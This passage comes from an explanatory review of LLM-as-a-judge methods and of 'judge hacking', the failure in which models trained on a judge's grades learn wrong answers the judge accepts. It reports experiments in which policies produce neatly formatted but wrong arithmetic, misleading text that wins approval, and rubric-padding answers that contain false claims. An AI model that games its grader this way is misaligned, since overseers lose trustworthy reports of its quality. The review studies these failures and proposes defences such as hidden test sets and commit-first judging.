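Overriding "Paris" is arguably good sense, so these figures exaggerate the practical danger. When a correct reference contradicted a judge's mistaken answer, which is the more important case, the judges applied the reference about as accurately as their own answer. Judges resisted references most on long-settled facts and least on facts that change quickly. The most worrying references are therefore those that overturn something well established, such as a revised drug dose. A tester can check for this problem by replacing a few references and seeing whether the verdicts change to match.

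### Rubrics and narrow judges

When a task has no single right answer, an expert can write a rubric for the judge instead of a reference solution. Ma and colleagues found that marking schemes helped o3 judge olympiad proofs more than reference solutions did. But a detailed rubric takes expert time for each new problem, and it misses errors its author did not foresee, as Farrow and colleagues found with planted medical mistakes.

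Another approach is to split the verdict into narrow questions that apply to many problems. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does this for IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequality problems with short final answers. A very easy problem of this type is to find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model could test only a = b = 1, which shows that C cannot exceed 2, and answer 2. The answer is correct, but the model has not shown that the inequality holds for any other values of a and b.

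Five judges each look for one kind of fault, and a solution passes only if all five accept it:

| Judge | What it checks | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer matches the reference | 1.00 |
| Toy case | Whether a general claim rests only on examples | 0.91 |
| Logical gap | Whether steps are missing or unjustified | 0.96 |
| Approximation | Whether rounded numbers replace exact ones | 0.96 |
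| Calculation | Whether the arithmetic is right, using Python | 0.80 |

With narrow questions, the average F1 score is 0.93. A single judge asked to consider everything at once agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. Narrow questions suit a judge that cannot solve the problem, because it can often detect that an argument relies on one example without knowing how to complete the proof.

However, the 0.93 describes the five verdicts separately, not the final decision to pass or fail a solution. The calculation judge was right only 71% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, all five would be right on only about 60% of solutions. The final decision would be right more often, because one rejection is enough to fail a bad solution, but a good solution also fails if any one judge wrongly rejects it. In the headline result on IneqMath, 29 models gave the right final answer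 43% of the time on average, but their solutions passed all five judges only 5% of the time. Some of that drop may come from the judges' mistakes.

Sheng and colleagues chose the four kinds of faulty step after studying the mistakes models made on inequalities. Another field would need its own list, and a judge could still miss a flaw that isn't on it.

### Panels of judges

A developer who has no expert material can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

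The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need human labels to know which member was best.

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

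effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. Using different companies' models helped little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped either.

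Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation, because the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

More capable judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. More varied errors do not always make a panel more accurate. A panel of 11 strong and weak models was worth 3.8 independent judges but was right only 91.5% of the time. On a second set, about safety,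 the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three strong judges 68.0%.

Very large panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes on tasks like Kohli's. Replacing one or two members of a small panel improved its accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and choosing the replacements required human labels.

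Shared errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. In one set of simulated comparisons, Hossain and colleagues treated every vote by ten judges as a separate observation. In 28% of the comparisons, this produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each question once.

Panels are more useful for deciding which answers an expert should read. Kohli's panel was wrong on 37% of the pairs its members disagreed on and 9% of the pairs they all agreed on. Sending the cases that divide a panel to an expert would catch many errors, but a unanimous verdict is still not safe enough where a mistake could do serious harm.

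### Running code and looking things up

Tools can give a judge information that voting would not. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 34 judges that use tools and found that the most common uses were running code and searching for documents.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a user asks for a letter that is written entirely in capitals and uses the letter O at least 40 times. The first response is all in capitals and contains 58 Os, while the second contains 60 but has some lower-case words. A judge without tools counted 23 and 20, decided that both had failed, and preferred the second. A judge that wrote a short program got both counts right, found the lower-case words and chose the first.

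A tool helps only if the judge can use it well. Giving Qwen3 models a code interpreter improved their judging by less than 1% or made it worse. Xu and colleagues then trained the models on about 26,000 examples to use the interpreter. The trained judges beat judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% in single grading and 7.7% in pairwise grading. A version trained on the same examples without the interpreter was slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to calculate.

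Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added web search and code execution to several older judges. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers:

| Task and prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
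| Competition programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual answers, a better prompt provided most of the benefit of the search tool. The model also had to interpret the pages the tool found, so a judge that misreads a source can still reach the wrong verdict.

The gain on programming was much larger. Without tools, the judges did worse than guessing because they tended to prefer GPT-4's faulty programs to correct solutions from the original dataset, possibly for stylistic reasons. Running the programs removed that preference. But on simple programming tasks, where judges without tools were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools reduced accuracy by up to nine points.

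The closest test of a judge that cannot solve the problem used 116 school mathematics questions that GPT-4o had failed. With tools, the judges chose the right answer only about 56% of the time, and one judge with a detailed prompt and no tools did better. A likely reason is that running code can show whether a calculation was done correctly but not whether it was the right calculation to do, as with the lease question.

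### Formal proof checkers

A formal checker such as Lean can replace the judge's opinion entirely for mathematical proofs. The proof has to be written in a precise language, and the checker rejects any step that does not follow from the stated rules.

The main difficulty is translating the problem into a formal language. Sheng and colleagues kept IneqMath in ordinary mathematical language partly because formal systems require specialised skills and have a strict syntax. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean would therefore correctly accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, even though the claim is false in ordinary arithmetic.

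A failed attempt to formalise a proof does not show that the proof is wrong, because the translator may have failed to fill in a routine step. Acceptance by a formal checker is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than a failed attempt is that it is wrong.

### Judging a solution by its consequences

Problems in research mathematics often have neither a reference solution nor a formal translation. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a candidate solution by whether it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. A correct solution should contain a method that works on similar problems, while a wrong one should help less or mislead the model.

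An expert first writes one or two neighbouring questions that use the same main idea as the target problem. A solver model then receives the target problem, a candidate solution as a worked example, and one of the neighbouring questions. It answers many times, and its final answers are easy to check. With the same number of attempts at each neighbouring question, the candidate's score is

U = correct answers to the neighbouring questions / all attempts

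Suppose the solver attempts each of two neighbouring questions 32 times with candidate solution A in the prompt, and another 32 times with candidate solution B. With A, it gets 24 and 16 right, so A scores 40/64, or 0.63. With B, it gets 10 and 6 right, so B scores 16/64, or 0.25. A ranks higher, although nobody has checked either solution directly.

One target problem concerns a symmetry group called D₈. It reduces to counting certain subsets of the group, called left cells, of which there are 11,504. A wrong solution starts correctly but counts the group's irreducible representations instead and gets 170. The neighbouring question asks for the same quantity for another group, E₇. A solver that copies the mistake will count the wrong objects again, and comparing its result with the known answer for E₇ will reveal the error.

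Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 problems by mathematicians, along with 122 variants. More than half of the original problems had defeated every model they tried. Each original had an expert's solution and nine by models, of which four were right and five wrong. GPT-OSS-120B judged the solutions directly on a scale of 1 to 10, and also served as the solver for the new method. Both methods used 64 runs and a similar amount of computation:

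| Measure | Direct judging | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked solution is right | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A right solution scores above a wrong one (AUC) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| The expert's solution scores above the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

Choosing at random would rank a correct solution first about half the time. The largest gain was on the experts' own solutions, which were often terse. Direct judges seem to have marked them down for their style, but the solver can still learn the method from a short solution.

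The new method was also better at telling right solutions from wrong ones on problems the model could not solve. As problems became harder, the gap between right and wrong solutions shrank sharply in a direct judge's scores but remained in the consequence scores. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that direct judging had scored above average and the new method below average. About 71% left out steps that a reader would need, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning.

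The neighbouring questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. If the solver can answer them without help, a wrong solution will do little to worsen its answers, and if they are far beyond its ability, a right solution will not help enough. On a set of easier contest problems, direct judging ranked a right solution first 93.5% of the time, compared with only 85.6% for the new method.

The method also measures whether a solution is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. A solution with the right approach and one arithmetic error could still help the solver a lot, while a correct solution that only cites a known result might help it little. The scores only rank the candidates, so one will come first even if all are wrong.

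Good neighbouring questions are also expensive. Writers received about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. Son and colleagues tried cheaper, model-generated questions, keeping only those for which three models agreed on the answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC rose from 51% to 62% on one set and from 49% to 70% on another. These gains are less certain because a model, not an expert, labelled the solutions as right or wrong.

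### Choosing a remedy for each type of task

For a question with a short final answer, a verified reference is usually worth obtaining, because the judge then has little to do except compare the response with it. If nobody knows the answer, the tester should look for a property that code can check, such as whether a proposed solution satisfies the original equation. When the answer depends on a fact or a rule, a reliable source helps the judge more than a calculator does.

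If someone has already solved the problem, a marking scheme is a good starting point for judging a proof, and narrow judges can look for common faults. Translating the proof for a formal checker is worth the work when accepting a false proof would do serious harm. For a new research problem, consequence scores can help decide which solution a mathematician should read first, but the mathematician still has to check it.

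Evaluators should test a program before asking a judge about it. If the existing tests are weak, a model can propose more inputs, although someone has to establish the correct outputs. The judge can then focus on qualities that tests miss, such as readability.

Medical and legal advice rarely allows a complete mechanical check. Judges of such advice benefit most from expert-written criteria that list the dangerous errors, and from current sources for doses, statutes and other facts. A panel of judges can flag the answers it disagrees on for an expert to read, but the expert should also read a random sample of the answers every judge accepted.

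## Training a model on a judge's grades

A judge can do well in a trial that compares it with experts and still be a poor source of rewards. The trial measures how often the judge accepts the wrong answers that a model ordinarily writes. Training makes accepted answers more common and rejected ones rarer, so the model's wrong answers soon resemble those the judge has already accepted.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, of which 20 are right. Sixty of the wrong answers contain a kind of mistake that the judge always catches, and the other 20 contain a kind that it always misses. If the judge accepts every right answer, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Suppose training then eliminates the 60 rejected answers and leaves the rest in their old proportions. Half of the policy's answers are now right, and the judge accepts every answer. Its false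 positive rate rises to 100%, and J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, falls from 0.75 to 0, although the judge has not changed.

Accuracy rises from 20% to 50% in this example. In practice, the convincing mistake may be much easier for a policy to produce than the right answer, and then accuracy may not rise at all. Rad and colleagues' result that a policy keeps learning while J is above zero doesn't rule this out, because it assumes random errors.

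### Self-play on school mathematics

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far the judge-truth gap can grow in this way. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the model's own grades of its answers, an arrangement called self-play. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and graded them without a reference answer. Where it had accepted one answer and rejected another, direct preference optimisation made the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

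Zhou also switched off the policy's reasoning and made it answer in a short fixed format, so that it would produce more wrong answers that the judge might accept. These restrictions cut its accuracy to about 21%, compared with 84% on similar problems when it could reason at length.

To find out what training had really achieved, Zhou used a hidden set of 1,319 questions with known answers. A program compared the policy's final answers with the known ones, and neither the judge nor the training procedure ever had access to the results. The figures after training are averages over three runs:

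| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Share of answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge-truth gap | 51 points | 74 points |

Most of the final gap existed before training, because the judge's grades were already far too high. Training widened it by another 23 points without making the policy any better at mathematics.

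When Zhou used the same method but rewarded answers that matched the known ones, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's grades and true accuracy barely changed. This control experiment suggests that training on the judge's grades caused the larger change in the gap.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap follows from three quantities: the policy's accuracy, the judge's false positive rate (FPR) and its false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of right answers it rejects. Written with these rates, the earlier formula for the share of answers accepted is

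share accepted = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

Before training, Zhou's policy had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge had a false positive rate of 0.651 and a true positive rate of 0.964. The false negative rate was therefore 0.036, and

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507

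Adding the accuracy back gives 0.716, the share of answers that the judge accepted. In the most conservative of the three runs, training raised the false positive rate to 0.906 and left the true positive rate almost unchanged. J therefore fell from 0.31 to 0.06, which means the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

Since the false positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. This ceiling holds for any judge, so judge hacking can do the most damage on problems that the policy usually fails, which are often the ones a developer most wants it to learn. Zhou's policy started with a ceiling of 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74. When the same model could reason at length and solved 84% of the problems, the gap after training was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly too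 few answers.

Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing to the judge without reducing their number. Zhou applied the original, untrained judge to wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the figures were 44% and 93%. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average than the old ones, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

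Judge hacking occurred in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In those three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise.

### Whether other judges catch the mistakes

If the policy had learned only the quirks of one judge, a different judge should catch its mistakes. Zhou had several models regrade the answers of the trained Qwen3-4B policy. None of them except Qwen3-4B had taken part in the training:

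| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge, including the two from other companies, accepted more of the wrong answers than before. The panel did best, but it also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with J falling from 0.31 to 0.09. These figures come from the most conservative run. On average over three runs, the panel ended up accepting 65% of wrong answers.

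Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's false positive rate from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Kohli found that judges from different companies share many of their errors on ordinary material. A policy trained to satisfy several judges can therefore succeed by producing wrong answers that they all accept, and a judge not used in training is likely to accept those answers too.

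### Committing to an answer first

Commit-first judging worked much better than adding judges. Zhou compared two prompts on the same 128 questions, both showing the candidate's answer. With the first, the judge was told to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate's answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. With the second, the judge had to write down its own answer in a fixed form before making any comparison, and accept the candidate's answer only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, or about one answer in this sample.

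Hiding the candidate's answer altogether gave much the same result. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Llama 3.1 8B also improved, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed to its own answer first.

Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate's answer had biased the judge towards it. That is plausible, but commit-first judging also replaces the judge's opinion with a comparison between two answers, and it may let the judge reason at greater length. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the judge that solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Some of the improvement in that experiment may come from the longer reasoning.

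When Zhou used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat over two rounds.

### The bound on false positives

A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only when its own answer is the same, and its own answer must then be wrong too. This gives

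false positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it solved each problem independently before grading, its false positive rate should have been at most 7%. The rate was 1.2% under one prompt, well below that maximum, because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ. Under the other prompt it was 71.9%, about ten times the maximum. This is strong evidence that the judge was not solving the problems independently, even though that prompt told it to.

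The bound depends on three assumptions. The candidate's answer must not influence the judge's own answer, or the judge's solve accuracy in a separate test will be misleading. The judge must accept only answers that exactly match its own, which is feasible for a number but not for a legal opinion. And the solve accuracy must be measured on problems that the candidate got wrong, which are often harder than average.

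The bound also matters more in training than in a one-off test. In the earlier calculation, the false positive rate was (1 − s) × c, with s the judge's solve accuracy and c the chance that its wrong answer matches the candidate's. Before training, c may be small. But training rewards the policy whenever it reproduces one of the judge's mistakes, which can push c towards 1. If the judge is equally accurate on problems the candidate gets right and wrong, J then becomes

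s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

A judge that solves fewer than half of the problems could therefore end up accepting wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Zhou's experiment on code shows how committing first can fail. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose which one to keep. This method, called best-of-N selection, applies some of the pressure of training without changing the policy. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's grades and the truth grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.588 for the best of 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

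Committing first reduced the gap for the larger judge, Qwen3-8B, from 0.378 to 0.227, which is still large. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637. An increase that small could be chance, but committing first clearly did not help that judge.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) traces the same failure in detail. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in 12 batches of eight, and the two best programs from each batch guided the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which graded the program using a template from DeepEval, a popular evaluation toolkit. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

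One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. A typical program turned the ranges 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although there is a gap between them. Opus found the line responsible, described what it did and gave the program full marks for it. With commit-first judging, no program in either run scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

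On a task about reading written durations, commit-first judging had the opposite effect. The number of high-scoring but faulty programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because Opus's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed input. In one of the two runs, the final programs got exactly the same score on the hidden tests as Opus's faulty solution.

Gozel also had each judge try to solve each task three times on its own, which cost less than a pound. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the ranges task only once, so its perfect record as a commit-first judge on the ranges task may be partly luck. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the ranges task every time, and with ordinary judging only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. A developer can better predict whether committing first will work from a small test like this than from the judge's price or general reputation. The evidence is limited,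 though. Two of the four tasks showed no effect because Sonnet solved them from the start, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders.

Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge set-ups from eight evaluation toolkits and found none that used commit-first judging. Nine included instructions for the judge to work out the problem with the candidate's answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers under a similar prompt.

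### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In self-play the policy and the judge are the same model, so it is hard to tell which of them determines how far hacking goes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against separate, fixed judges, for a total of 12 policy-judge pairs. The judges had no reference answer and could not reason before answering. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang trained the policies with GRPO on GSM8K and tracked accuracy on 200 hidden questions.

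These are six of the pairs after 150 training steps, along with two control runs in which the reward came from the known answers:

| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
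| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Known answers | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| Known answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy rose by no more than four points in any pair, and it fell sharply under the weakest judges.

The controls, which were trained on known answers, help show how much of this was due to the judges. On 500 fresh problems, the 1.5B control gained 5.4 points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' grades kept that policy from an improvement it could have made. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points even with known answers, and the interval included zero, so its failure to improve under the better judges may have had nothing to do with them. The steep falls under the weakest judges are more clearly due to the judges, because training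 on known answers caused no such fall.

The mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Policies tended to fool a judge less deeply when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. Wang measured this skill by AUC, and its correlation with the depth of hacking across the 12 pairs was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, policies fooled the larger judge less, but size was a poor predictor across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training closed 37% of the gap between the starting false positive rate and 100% for the Qwen judge, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo 2.

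Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance count against the idea that a judge's lead over the policy matters, rather than its skill alone. In one, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. But with only 12 pairs and two policies, skill and lead give very similar predictions, and the difference between their correlations was not statistically clear. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than their policies.

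### Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied medical and scientific questions graded with rubrics, a more realistic case than school mathematics, where known answers make a judge unnecessary. They trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three leading models as a stricter check.

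At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Many of the errors were simple, such as crediting an answer that gave only one of the two pieces of information a criterion required.

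A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. After training with the stronger judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78% when it compared them without the rubric. The trained policy's answers covered more points, but they were longer and contained more false claims. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised mistakes. Farrow and colleagues had found that rubrics miss planted medical errors, and training seems to have exploited the same weakness here. However, the panel consists of models and could share some of the training judge's blind spots.

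### What a static test misses

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how a policy trained on its grades will turn out. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which they treated as the true standard for general chat tasks. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. On fixed answers, the two kinds agreed with the standard to a similar degree. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for a 14B judge that did not reason and 0.86 for a 4B judge that did.

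Policies trained with judges that did not reason all ended up with high scores from their own judge and low scores from the standard. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall in the standard's scores. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the standard too, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to win the judge's approval with misleading text that failed to do what the user asked. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also preferred this policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

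A reasoning judge is therefore harder to exploit, but a model trained on its grades can still learn to fool it. The successful reasoning judges had learned from the standard's written reasoning, which may be why text that fooled them also fooled the standard. Checking one judge with another may not catch the problem, since two model judges outside the training loop gave this policy excellent marks.

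A judge that is less accurate on a static test can also train a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0–10 scale made verdicts less accurate in all four settings tested, but the policies trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more to learn from. The gains were mostly small, and another model measured them, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with known answers would be.

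### Predicting judge hacking before training

A policy can exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × judge's false positive rate on that flaw

With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A flaw that gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The policy is likely to exploit the first flaw sooner, although someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

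Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges and 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics. All the judges had the reference answer but still accepted some of these. In 12 runs the policy came to exploit one of these kinds of answer, and the first it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false positive rate alone identified the right kind in only six of those runs. One judge was more accurate than another on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the less accurate judge in only one.

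Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When the judge accepts an empty answer to a hard problem, that answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, most answers earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces each one less.

The main limitation is that the researchers had to plant the flaws by adding examples to the policy's earlier training data. The untrained policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too rarely for training to find them. The method also needs a list of flaws to look for, and the fluent wrong solutions in Zhou's and Wang's experiments would not be on it.

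Test suites for code allow a similar audit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled programs from the untrained model and looked for wrong ones that passed the original tests. Tasks where this happened more often also tended to give the policy more undeserved rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But after 400 steps, the policy was only 0.2 points less accurate on new problems than a policy trained with much more thorough tests, and undeserved rewards had not become more common.

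### Checks before training

A developer should first measure the policy's accuracy and the judge's solve accuracy on a sample of problems with known answers. If the policy fails most of the problems, the judge-truth gap can grow large. If the judge fails most of them too, having it commit to its own answer before grading is unlikely to help, and the developer should look for a reference answer or a mechanical check instead.

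Best-of-N selection can show how training on a judge's grades might go, and it takes little compute. The untrained policy writes 16 answers to each question, the judge picks the one it rates highest, and the developer compares the picks with the known answers. If the judge's grades for its picks rise with the number of answers but accuracy does not, training will probably also widen the gap between grades and accuracy. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, how often the policy's answers trigger it gives some idea of how soon the policy might exploit it.

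### Checks during training

The most useful safeguard is a hidden set of questions with known answers, like the one Zhou used. The judge regularly grades the current policy's answers to these questions, and a program checks the same answers against the known ones. The developer should track both the gap between the two sets of grades and the judge's false positive rate, because the false positive rate can rise while the gap stays small if the policy is also getting more answers right. With 200 questions and a gap of around 0.3, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a change like the one in Zhou's experiment but not a slow drift.

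The known answers must stay out of the judge's prompt and the reward. Repeatedly using the same questions to adjust the judge or choose between versions of the policy would also inflate the policy's results on them. A second hidden set of questions, used only at the end, avoids this.

Accuracy on the training questions is not a good substitute for accuracy on the hidden questions. In Wang's experiment with the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's training accuracy rose from 24% to 39%, but its accuracy on the hidden questions did not improve. The training figure came from randomly sampled answers, while the hidden-question figure came from the policy's most likely answer to each question. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more consistently. A developer should therefore generate answers to the hidden questions the same way at every check.

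The checks have to continue throughout the run, because a run that shows no problem for the first few hundred steps may still go wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a known bias, such as a preference for self-praise, and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. In the six runs where this happened, it began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the habit the judge favoured already tended to appear in good answers.

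For medical advice or legal drafting, where no program can check the answers, experts can grade a random sample of answers from each of several checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced them. Between these reviews, a stronger judge from a different model family can regrade the policy's answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and counts the criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. A rise in this count is good evidence of hacking, but agreement between the two judges is only weak evidence against it, because the policies in experiments by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues often fooled outside judges too.

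Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal of whether training is still improving the policy that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities move closer together. Once they stop converging, further training is probably no longer improving the policy. In all four main runs, the signal had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. There was only one run for each set-up, and the signal cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

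Developers should also save the policy regularly, because the best version may not be the last. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studies a policy trained with a weaker judge, points out that developers cannot tell when the policy peaked without known answers.

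## When the trained model becomes better than its judge

A judge may have to grade a policy that is better at the task than it is. This can happen when a developer uses an existing model to judge the training of its successor, or when a policy that starts out slightly worse than its judge overtakes it during training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in August 2026, using more capable models and harder problems than Zhou's and Wang's experiments on school mathematics.

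### A policy that overtakes its judge

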